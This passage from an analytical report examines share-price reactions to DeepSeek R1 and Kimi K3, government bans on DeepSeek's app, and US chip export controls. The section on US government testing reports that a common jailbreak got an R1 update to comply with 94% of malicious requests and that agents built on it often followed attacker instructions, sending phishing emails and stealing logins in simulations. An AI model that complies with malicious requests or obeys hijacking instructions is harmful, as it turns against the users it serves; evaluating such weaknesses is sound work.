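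Some coverage still encouraged investors to see K3 as cheaper. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) compared K3's output price of $15 with Fable 5's $50, using the per-token measure that favors K3. Some investors may well have sold because they believed K3 was another R1.

### Two sell-offs, eighteen months apart

Taboga compares share prices around both releases. His figures are raw returns, meaning plain percentage changes with no allowance for the market.

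| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US chip index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

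The index falls were nearly identical, but the biggest losers were chip firms in 2025 and, in 2026, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), two Chinese labs that compete directly with Moonshot. Taboga argues that R1 changed investors' view of how much hardware AI needs, whereas K3 added one more credible supplier at the going price. A new supplier hurts companies that sell little besides a model. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop AI models, but they have large businesses elsewhere, and their shares fell only slightly or rose.

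This reading is sensible, and the pricing evidence supports it. But the comparison of losers is weaker than it looks. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax was publicly listed by January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt their shares as badly.

The index falls also match partly because of the dates chosen. Taboga measures from the close on the first day to the close on the last, so the R1 window contains one trading day and the K3 window two. 张 (2026), in *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索*, dates K3's release to the early hours of 17 July in Beijing, which was Thursday afternoon in New York. Zhitongcaijing's *Zhitong Hong Kong Stock Exchange Unravels* reported that the US chip index fell more than 4% in Thursday's session, but much of that session came before the release. That leaves a fall of less than 2% for Friday, the first full US trading day after the release, compared with 9.1% on the Monday in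 DeepSeek's R1 window.

Nvidia fell 4.6% over the two-day K3 window. With the same assumed beta of 2, the market's decline accounts for 3.0 percentage points of that, leaving an abnormal return of −1.6%, compared with −14.0% in one day for R1.

Taboga's two-day window for Zhipu includes a loss that K3 can hardly have caused and leaves out one that it may have caused. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) reports that Zhipu fell 28.5% on 17 July. For Taboga's two-day figure of 35.1% to be right, Zhipu must also have lost about 9% on 16 July, before the release. It fell another 19.6% on Monday 20 July, after his window closed.

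Other news was moving prices in both periods:

- **January 2025:** companies were reporting earnings. On 21 January President Trump had also announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, which matters for any study whose window covers the whole week.
- **July 2026, generally:** this was earnings season too. Investors were already marking down chip companies, and the war between the US and Iran was escalating, with heavy US strikes on the night of 16 July.
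- **TSMC, July 2026:** the Taiwanese chip manufacturer fell 7.3% on 17 July. Asia Times reported that its forecast profit margin of 65% to 67% had missed the 70% that the market expected.
- **Zhipu, July 2026:** on 8 July, early investors became free to sell their shares for the first time. The next day the company announced a sale of new shares worth about HK$31 billion.

Zhipu's share price had also risen steeply. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was at times worth over HK$1 trillion, about $128 billion, on revenue of $106 million the previous year. According to 张, the shares rose from HK$1,097 on 12 June, just before GLM-5.2 came out, to a peak of HK$2,980. TechWeb's figures imply a price of about HK$1,550 on the eve of K3, so the shares had already lost almost half their peak value. On K3's first day they fell to HK$1,107, roughly their price before GLM-5.2. K3 may have ended a bubble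 that was already deflating, which is close to 张's view that it was only the trigger.

Taboga accepts that his figures can't separate the effects of the releases from those of the other news. He adds that the releases could have done more damage than the figures show, because good news on the same days could have hidden part of it.

The figures for unlisted US labs are even less reliable. Futures on the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic, which traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, fell 5.0% and 1.8% in the K3 window. At the valuations 张 gives, $852 billion and $965 billion, those falls amount to a loss of about $60 billion. A market analyst quoted in *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* put the loss at $314 billion. A gap that wide suggests that these markets were too thin, or the calculations too different, for either number to be very reliable.

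Adoption shocks could make labs careless through pressure from shareholders, so it matters whose shares fell. The biggest losers in January 2025 were chip companies, which had no say over when a model was ready for release. Among the large companies that built models, Alphabet's shares fell moderately and Meta's rose, while OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shareholders. If R1 made US labs hurry, share prices were probably not the main reason. The evidence for such pressure is somewhat stronger for July 2026. Alphabet and Meta fell by more than 5%, and Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026) noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to list their shares. But Alphabet had lost more than 4% on the Thursday alone.

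### Studies with a proper benchmark

Several researchers have calculated abnormal returns for R1's release. The most careful study is Zhao's *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2025), a preliminary draft from Singapore Management University. It examines companies that might use AI rather than sell it. When a strong model becomes free to download and can run on a company's own machines, these firms should save money and worry less about sending secrets to a supplier.

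The sample covers 3,474 US companies, excluding AI developers and makers of computers and chips. Zhao searched the transcripts of their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", and classed the 733 companies that had used any of them as exposed to generative AI. The window runs from 21 January, the first US trading day after the release, to 28 January, when US Google searches for DeepSeek peaked. The benchmark adjusts for the market, company size and how highly investors value a company's assets.

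Exposed companies gained about 1.2% relative to the others. The effect was larger among firms with less access to finance and among those with more secrets to protect, as the explanation predicts. The gain did not reverse over the following month. The effect was near zero in two placebo tests, one that replaced the AI terms with words about tariffs and one that used the six trading days before the release. The excluded AI developers and hardware makers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

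The direction of the result is believable, but its size is uncertain. The estimate is 2.6 standard errors from zero once Zhao controls for company characteristics and industry. The standard error allows for shocks common to a whole industry but otherwise treats companies' unexplained returns as independent, although they all cover the same six days. Exposed firms were mostly in software, publishing and services, and investors who sold chip shares on 27 January may have moved their money into software companies for reasons unrelated to open weights.

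Zhao multiplies 1.2% by the exposed companies' combined value of $16.7 trillion and gets a gain of about $200 billion. This is probably too high, because the effect was stronger among small companies, which make up little of the total.

Li (2025), in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, studied 152 AI-related companies on the mainland Chinese exchanges, using a 120-day estimation window. Their shares earned a cumulative abnormal return of 5.9% over the ten trading days after the release. Makers of chips, servers and other computing equipment gained most, at 15.1% over ten days and 28.7% over twenty, whereas Nvidia's shares fell. If investors in China had also concluded that AI would need less hardware, the Chinese equipment makers' shares should have fallen too. Those investors more likely expected Chinese demand to grow and local suppliers to win it.

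Li's averages depend heavily on the benchmark. Li uses the CSI 300, an index of the 300 largest mainland companies, for the main results and the CSI 1000, which covers smaller companies, for a check.

| Trading days around the release | CAR against CSI 300 | CAR against CSI 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to +10 | +5.9% | +1.1% |
| 0 to +20 | +3.6% | −4.2% |
| −10 to +10 | +4.6% | −3.2% |

Changing the index flips the sign in two of these three windows, although Li concludes that the findings hold. The significance tests also count each company once for every day of the window, which turns 152 companies into 1,672 observations and makes the results look about 3.3 times as statistically strong as they are. After correcting for this, the 1.1% gain is within one standard error of zero. The 5.9% gain is still significant, but only when measured against the index that resembles the sample less.

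Li's estimation window, which is meant to capture normal returns, also includes the surge in Chinese shares after the government announced stimulus measures in September 2024. The study is decent evidence that Chinese computing suppliers did well after R1, but poor evidence about Chinese AI companies as a whole.

Two smaller studies add little. *Silicon Disruption* (2025) reports a significant negative reaction in US semiconductor shares, which agrees with the raw figures. Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues (2026), in *Deepseek’s Launch Market Reaction on American Techology Sector Issuers*, examined eleven of the largest US technology companies from ten days before the release to ten days after. They found negative abnormal returns before, during and after the release, and took this as a sign that DeepSeek disrupted the market. But R1 can't have caused losses before its release unless word had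 leaked, which suggests that something else was pushing those shares down or that the benchmark was wrong. The release also fell on the day of Trump's inauguration, when US markets were closed for a holiday.

### Why the fall came a week late

If stock prices respond to news immediately, R1 should have moved them on 21 January. DeepSeek had published the training cost that supposedly alarmed investors even earlier, with R1's base model in late December, a month before the Monday of the crash.

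One explanation is that the cost figure meant little until R1 showed how good a cheaply trained model could become and outside experts had tested it. Investors who don't read technical reports needed someone to explain them.

Another explanation is that investors took the app's popularity as a sign that others would sell. Someone who understood the cost claim in December had little reason to sell while other investors ignored it. Once DeepSeek was the most downloaded app in the country and widely covered in the news, that person had a reason to sell before others did. The app's success was not in itself bad news for chipmakers, since more users need more computing. So the timing of the sell-off fits the spread of attention that Huynh and colleagues traced on Bluesky better than it fits new information about hardware.

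The delay also makes it hard to choose which dates to study. A researcher who picks 24 to 27 January because prices fell then is certain to find a large fall, and Taboga concedes that his boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Zhao's end date is better chosen because it comes from search data, and the result holds for several other windows. But a week-long window also includes the Stargate announcement, which may have lifted AI shares on the days just before they dropped.

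By July 2026 investors reacted faster. K3 was a surprise because, as Gordon reported, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others had expected a Chinese model to take another six months to get this close to the best US ones. Zhipu's investors sold the same morning. They had seen in 2025 what could happen to people who waited, and they already had reasons to be nervous.

### Was it an overreaction?

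Many analysts immediately thought the market had overreacted. Confino quotes a note from the investment bank Jefferies on the day of the crash that called the reaction "largely overdone", and analysts at other firms argued that cheaper AI would bring in more customers and so increase demand for chips. US chip shares rallied the next day, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*. Nvidia regained about 9% but was still roughly 10% below Friday's price.

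Nvidia's customers didn't cut their orders. Within two weeks of the crash, Alphabet told investors it would spend about $75 billion on capital investment in 2025, and Amazon about $100 billion, both far more than the year before. Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Ji and Pedone cite a Morgan Stanley projection that the largest technology companies could spend over $1 trillion in 2027. By the time K3 arrived, Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world.

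Whether cheaper AI raises or lowers spending on hardware depends on how strongly use responds to cost. If the cost of a unit of AI work is p and use grows in proportion to p to the power −e, where e is the elasticity of demand, then total spending S follows

$$S \propto p^{\,1-e}$$

If the cost falls to a tenth, spending shrinks to about 32% of its former level when e is 0.5, but grows to about 3.2 times its former level when e is 1.5. The bulls' argument is known as the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased coal consumption. Taboga thinks it describes what happened after R1. Nvidia's revenue is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because sales might have grown even faster if models had stayed expensive.

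None of this makes the sellers of January 2025 irrational. Confino points out that it is reasonable to leave an investment when new information may undermine the assumptions behind it. Suppose Nvidia was worth 100 on the Friday, and R1 gave investors reason to see a one-in-three chance that weaker demand would halve that. A fair price on the Monday was then

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 100 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 50 \approx 83$$

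which is a fall of 17%. If demand held up, the price would climb back, and Monday's price would still have been right given what people knew. One good outcome can't refute a one-in-three risk.

The size and speed of the swings are harder to defend. A 17% fall followed by a 9% rise would make sense only if investors had learned a great deal overnight, and no news on the Tuesday seems big enough. Some of the Monday selling was therefore probably excessive, and Friday's price may have been too high as well. In *AI stock rout*, Morningstar kept its estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share, between Friday's close of about $143 and Monday's of about $118. On that estimate, about half of the fall corrected a price that was too high.

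Two episodes are too few to show whether investors habitually overreact to surprise releases. Researchers would need to study many releases, including ones that didn't move share prices, such as DeepSeek's next major model, V4. It came out in April 2026 with near-frontier performance, ran on Chinese-made Huawei processors and later sold for $0.87 per million output tokens, about a seventeenth of K3's price. Gordon recalls that it shook markets less than its predecessor had. If a model's low price alone drove share prices, V4 should have hurt them more than K3 did.

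## Government records on foreign apps and models: bans, warnings and inaction

Italy issued an order against DeepSeek's app on 30 January 2025, three days after investors sold off chip shares, and Australia followed on 4 February. Such orders include a date, a legal ground and a list of who must obey, so they are firmer evidence than a share price. They are weaker evidence of motive, because a data-protection authority has to justify its order on data-protection grounds, whatever made it look at the app that week.

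### Orders against the app

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two companies behind DeepSeek on 28 January to ask how they handled Italians' data. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they replied that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from the Italian stores, and that EU data law did not apply to them. The Garante disagreed because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, and DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy.

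The Garante then found several breaches. DeepSeek had not given a legal basis for each use of personal data, its privacy policy was incomplete and only in English, it stored the data in China without the safeguards the law requires, and it had no representative in the EU. Before finishing its investigation, the Garante used Article 58 of the GDPR to order the companies to immediately stop processing the data of anyone in Italy.

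The order did less than the word "block" suggests. It bound the companies, not their users, the app was already unavailable in Italian app stores, and people who had registered earlier could still log in on the website. In its press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante noted that millions of people had downloaded DeepSeek within days, which was the closest it came to citing the app's sudden popularity as a reason for the order.

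The Garante had also blocked an American product, ChatGPT, in March 2023, 120 days after its release. It let ChatGPT return about a month later, after OpenAI changed its privacy notices. The Garante issued its order against DeepSeek only ten days after R1's release, probably because it now had a precedent and because DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it.

Australia's DeepSeek ban applies to federal bodies, not the public. The head of the Department of Home Affairs can issue binding directions to those bodies under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the federal government's security rules. The department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists one from 4 February 2025 that requires them to prevent the use of DeepSeek's products and web services and to remove any they find. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* quotes the department's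 secretary, Stephanie Foster, explaining that the app collected a great deal of data and that a foreign government could demand it. A similar direction on TikTok dates from April 2023.

By October 2025 Australia had a broader standard for government technology, with a denylist. iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers* reported that the Department of Home Affairs had publicly named only TikTok, DeepSeek and software from the Russian security firm Kaspersky as being on the list. Other Chinese firms offered chatbots under the same laws, so officials probably examined DeepSeek partly because it was famous.

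About 1.2 million smartphone users in South Korea opened DeepSeek in the fourth week of January, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). The Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, tested the app and found that it was sending user information to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend downloads while it fixed the problems, and the company did so on 15 February. The Korea Times' *Korean DeepSeek users' data sent to ByteDance* (2025) describes the suspension as voluntary. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the service in a browser. Ministries, Samsung, Hyundai and the four largest banking groups banned DeepSeek at work.

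In April the commission released its full findings. DeepSeek had sent Korean users' prompts to Volcano, a ByteDance subsidiary, without their consent, and had no way to check users' ages at registration, although it claimed not to collect data from children under 14. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported that the commission's recommendations would carry the force of a correction order if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days. Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they had stopped. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the company had published a Korean privacy policy, named the foreign firms that received data and let users opt out of having their text used for training. Officials had not yet verified that Volcano had deleted the text it already held.

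The Czech Republic acted in July 2025, long after the initial excitement over DeepSeek. Its cyber security agency, NÚKIB, rated DeepSeek's services a "High" threat, which operators of critical infrastructure and important state systems must consider in their risk assessments. NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) cites Chinese law, which obliges companies to help the intelligence services, and flaws in the iPhone app, which sent some data unencrypted and used an outdated cipher with the key written into the code. Days after R1's release, security researchers had also found an open DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats. The government went further than the warning and gave ministries 30 days to stop using DeepSeek on state-owned devices (NÚKIB, 2025).

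| Government | Date in 2025 | Days after the sell-off of 27 January | Legal ground | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | 3 | GDPR | DeepSeek's handling of data from anyone in Italy |
| Australia | 4 February | 8 | Protective Security Policy Framework | Federal systems and devices |
| South Korea | 15 February | 19 | Personal Information Protection Act, through a recommendation | New downloads by the public |
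| Czech Republic | 9 July | 163 | Cyber Security Act, and a government resolution | Critical infrastructure (warning); state devices (ban) |

NÚKIB counted ten countries and territories that had taken measures by 4 April 2025, including Norway and India, and argued that the variety of the group showed the concern was objective. The argument would be stronger if the ten had reached their conclusions separately, but officials copy each other's measures and share information. The state of Victoria based its guideline on the Australian federal direction, and NÚKIB itself relied partly on information from foreign partners.

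### US states and Congress

Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. The market news also reached officials in Tennessee, where the state's AI Advisory Council took up DeepSeek on 29 January, two days after the sell-off. The council's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025) opens with the model's low cost and a loss of more than $1 trillion in market value.

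Congress moved more slowly. Members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. It would require a federal council to list AI systems made by companies from adversary countries, including China, and would bar federal agencies from buying or using them without an exemption. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025, although that December's defence authorisation act included a narrower ban on DeepSeek's AI in the Defense Department. The bill was probably not in force in July 2026 either, because officials were still considering the kind of procurement restriction it would impose.

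### Why a rule on the app misses the weights

All these authorities were mainly worried about where a user's text goes, which for an open-weight model depends on who runs it.

| Way of using a DeepSeek model | Where the user's text goes | Does a ban on DeepSeek's services cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek's servers in China | Yes |
| Another company's product that calls DeepSeek's API | The same servers, perhaps without the user knowing | Usually, but it is hard to detect |
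| The weights on a US or European cloud service | The cloud company | No |
| The weights on the user's own machines | Nowhere else | No |

The law also distinguishes between DeepSeek's app and its model. When an Italian firm runs R1 itself, the firm is responsible under the GDPR for the personal data it feeds in, and DeepSeek receives no data that an order could stop it from processing. Microsoft began offering R1 on its own cloud on 29 January 2025, the day before the Italian order. In May its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app. The two policies are consistent if the concern is data being sent to China.

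Some governments left this gap deliberately. The Czech measures exempt open-source models that run locally and cannot contact DeepSeek's servers. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* has a similar exemption, provided the entire codebase is open to inspection.

This condition fits language models badly. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, and nobody can read 671 billion numbers the way a programmer reads code. Running the model locally stops it from sending chats to China but doesn't fix flaws in its behaviour, which come with the weights.

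### What the US government's tests found

The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), studied those flaws. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to evaluate Chinese models. On 30 September 2025, eight months after the sell-off, it published results for DeepSeek's R1, a May 2025 update of R1, and the newer V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 as the comparison models. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them for performance.

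The best US model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber security, where the US model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals. The updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI then tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker tries to divert a model from its user's task. Agents built on the updated R1 were 12 times as likely as those built on US frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and stole login details. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

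I think the hijacking result matters most because it affects honest users and running the model locally does not prevent it. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) notes that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines. The flaw is therefore in the version that the Czech and Victorian rules exempt. CAISI also tested the DeepSeek model that did best on security, which favored DeepSeek. A ratio of 12 can mislead without the underlying rates, but no rate can exceed 100%, so the US models must have obeyed the hijacking instructions in fewer than about 8% of cases.

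The jailbreak result matters less than it seems, because anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing. This applies to R1 and equally to gpt-oss, an open American model.

The cost finding is the weakest. NIST's summary states that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable US ones, but the evidence is a single comparison in which a US model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the US model as GPT-5-mini, a small and cheap model. The comparison supports only the claim that one US model was cheaper for similar performance. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more, but the correct figure is about 54% more, since 1/0.65 is about 1.54. In January, R1 had cost a small fraction of its nearest US rival's price, so US prices had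 fallen a long way by September.

MeriTalk also pointed out that CAISI had left out Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that had produced misinformation and hateful text. The four "US models" in the summary all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went well beyond the data when he concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", because CAISI had tested only three models from one foreign firm.

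CAISI's later evaluations make it harder to dismiss the office as a mouthpiece. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found that the model cost less than others of similar capability, the opposite of the headline about V3.1. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%, but on a test CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public benchmarks may overstate the ability of models whose developers can train towards them. Overall, V4 lagged about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

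### China's embrace of DeepSeek

The Chinese government, by contrast, was quick to recognise DeepSeek. On 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a symposium held by Premier Li Qiang. NÚKIB treats this as a sign of close ties to the government. The invitation must have come before the app's success, so it shows that officials already thought the company important, although the premier consults people from many fields at such meetings. On 17 February, after the app had become famous, Liang was among the business leaders who met President Xi Jinping.

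In February the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek for tasks such as processing documents, and assigned each a human official as its guardian. NÚKIB counted at least 20 state-owned enterprises in energy, communications, finance and construction that had connected DeepSeek's products to their systems, and almost 20 companies in the car industry that had signed partnerships. These counts are a rough guide, because NÚKIB was collecting evidence of danger and a company may announce a partnership but then use the model very little.

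Of the official responses to R1, Chinese offices' adoption of the model comes closest to putting deployment ahead of caution. An office that starts using a model within weeks of its release has had little time to test it. But Chinese offices could keep citizens' data off DeepSeek's servers by hosting the open weights themselves, a precaution the Czech rules also accept.

### Kimi K3 and the debate over banning weights

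When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the argument in Washington moved from apps to the models themselves. Axios reported on 20 July, four days after the release, that parts of the Trump administration wanted to make Chinese models harder for US companies to use. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the options that officials had discussed:

- putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that US suppliers need a licence to sell to
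- security advisories from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office
- an executive order making US companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability if someone compromised them
- Commerce Department rules against Chinese open models, based on its powers over supply chains

Few of these ideas were new. The Commerce Department had examined the Entity List option and circulated its draft rules in 2025, but officials who worried about harming innovation had stopped them. K3 revived the proposals after several of those officials had left. A source told Axios that the administration now favoured a "slower and more durable" approach that used procurement rules, the threat of the Entity List and public pressure on companies.

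David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, objected that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". The title of an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, presented openness as a national interest. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that the president was also under pressure from the popularity of Chinese models, which many companies preferred to more powerful but more expensive American ones.

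Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, noted that developers around the world, including in the United States, could use, copy, modify and distribute them. In the eleven days before the weights were published, a US restriction on Moonshot's own service would have covered nearly all American use of K3. After that, any rule would also have to deal with copies of the model.

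CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested K3 together that month. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, but it was much less skilled than the best US models. On 41 tasks involving weaknesses in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web code, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, so the results reflect the models' abilities rather than what the public can do with each product.

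By then, according to a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, CAISI had lost one leader in April after four days and another in July after three months. Khanna also cited reports that it had stopped publishing its findings on censorship in Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan had told it to study. He opposes the administration, and Lutnick had not yet given the explanations Khanna requested. The turnover came just as Chinese models were getting closer to American ones.

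The clearest federal rule of the following months came on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced US chips in other countries' data centres (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Documented federal activity on the models themselves was mostly testing. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes an entry on Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August. No general ban on private use of Chinese weights is on record, and one would be hard to miss. Informal pressure and procurement decisions leave few public traces, so the "slower and more durable" approach could have gone further than the documents show.

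### The case for restriction and the case against

The data protection argument has the best evidence. South Korea's regulator found that the app sent users' text abroad without consent, and the Chinese laws that NÚKIB cites do exist. NÚKIB also judged it "highly likely", based partly on classified information, that China would use DeepSeek's products for intelligence work, but the public record contains no confirmed case. South Korea's experience suggests that a regulator with leverage can get much of what it wants without a permanent ban. These points apply to the app and the API but not to model weights run on a domestic server.

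Some supporters of restriction worry more about misuse. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that strong guardrails can make open-source models secure, but argues that DeepSeek is far easier to exploit because its design lets users alter its safety mechanisms. CAISI's jailbreak results support the point that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak, although users can strip the safeguards from other open-weight models too. A ban that applied to American companies would mostly stop people who obey the law, because it would not take the weights away from criminals who have already downloaded them or apply to criminals abroad.

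The hijacking evidence instead supports a rule aimed at whoever gives an easily hijacked model control of email or files. Of the measures Axios reported, the order on hosting comes closest to this, because cloud companies liable for security failures would have a reason to test models before offering them. But if the liability were unlimited, few companies would host Chinese models, and the order would amount to a ban.

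Sacks's argument about competition has some support. According to Axios's sources, large AI companies or their allies had brought proposals against open models to the administration every few months. That is a good reason to check their security claims, but it does not make the claims false, and CAISI's measurements do not depend on who benefits from them. Competition also matters for safety. If cheap foreign rivals push US labs to hurry, restricting them might relieve the pressure, but no government has tried this on a scale that would show whether it works.

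*Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who predicted that Washington could not enforce a ban and would hurt its own companies. They are right that Washington could not enforce a ban on private downloads, but they are probably wrong about the large cloud providers, which are few, easy to inspect and want to keep their government contracts.

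After South Korea suspended the app, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained that other countries were overstretching the idea of security. That complaint fits Italy and South Korea poorly, since both applied general privacy laws, Italy had used the same law against OpenAI, and South Korea let the app return. It fits parts of the American record better, especially where Lutnick generalized from three flawed models to foreign AI.

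## Government records on chip exports: what the shocks were taken to prove

Unlike bans on DeepSeek's app, which restrict who uses a Chinese model, US controls on AI chips restrict the hardware a Chinese lab can buy to build one. When R1 and later Kimi K3 turned out stronger than expected, both opponents of the controls and people who wanted tighter ones cited the models as proof of their position.

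### How the controls work

Training a frontier model takes thousands of AI chips working together for weeks. The chip properties that matter most are processing power (calculations per second) and interconnect speed (how fast a chip exchanges results with other chips). On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both. The Standard's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips* described the aim as freezing China's development of supercomputers for nuclear weapons and AI.

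A chip that exceeded only one of the two limits, on processing power and interconnect speed, was still legal. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design such a chip, and that Chinese buyers would meanwhile fall back on a model from 2017. But Nvidia builds fuses into its chips to switch off defective parts. It blew fuses on its A100 chips to slow the interconnect, left the processing power unchanged and sold them to China as the A800. With a little more re-engineering, it made the H800 from the newer H100. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not change the limits until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the year to the end of October 2023 exceeded $9 billion, although that figure includes chips with little use in AI.

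| Nvidia chip | What it is | When US rules allowed sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | The leading AI chip until 2022 | Until October 2022 |
| H100 | The A100's successor | Never |
| A800 and H800 | A100 and H100 with a slower interconnect | October 2022 to October 2023 |
| H20 | A weaker relative of the H100, made for China | Until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
| H200 | An H100 with more and faster memory | From January 2026, with conditions |
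| GB300 | Part of the newer Blackwell line | Never |

The H20 is poor at training models, but its fast memory makes it good at running them. Restricting H20 exports therefore does more to limit how many people a Chinese lab can serve than to limit how good its next model will be.

### Two readings of one model

On 29 January 2025, two days after the sell-off, two commentaries drew opposite conclusions from DeepSeek's success. One was Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). Its argument, with the steps spelled out, is:

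1. The US restricted chips to hold back Chinese AI.
2. DeepSeek built a model close to the best American ones anyway.
3. It managed this because the shortage of chips pushed Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently.
4. So the controls are not working, and may even be speeding China up.

The second premise is true, and the third has some support. DeepSeek designed its training methods to reduce traffic between chips, which was the H800's weakness. But CSIS points out that DeepSeek's parent company, a high-speed trading firm, was obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed, and that American labs were pursuing the same efficiencies. Nvidia's engineers also helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s, according to company records described in a letter to the Commerce Secretary from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026). The chairman concedes in the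 letter that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist at the time and that Nvidia was giving it standard support.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. Controls can slow a country down without stopping it, so judging them requires estimating how good DeepSeek's model would have been with unlimited H100s. DeepSeek also trained R1's base model on H800s, which Nvidia had been free to sell to China until October 2023. R1 is therefore good evidence about the flawed rules of 2022 but very little evidence about the tighter ones that replaced them.

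The idea that scarcity had spurred innovation still spread quickly. Within weeks, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) suggested in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that the US CHIPS Act might have accidentally encouraged Chinese innovation. But that law mainly subsidises American chip factories, and the Commerce Department imposed the export restrictions.

The other commentary was an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. His argument runs roughly as follows:

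1. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year, and DeepSeek's savings were in line with that trend.
2. Labs spend such savings on training smarter models, so they want as many chips as before.
3. Several companies could match each other on reasoning models in early 2025 only because the technique was new and nobody had yet spent much on it.
4. As labs scale the technique up, those with more chips will pull ahead, so the controls matter more than before.

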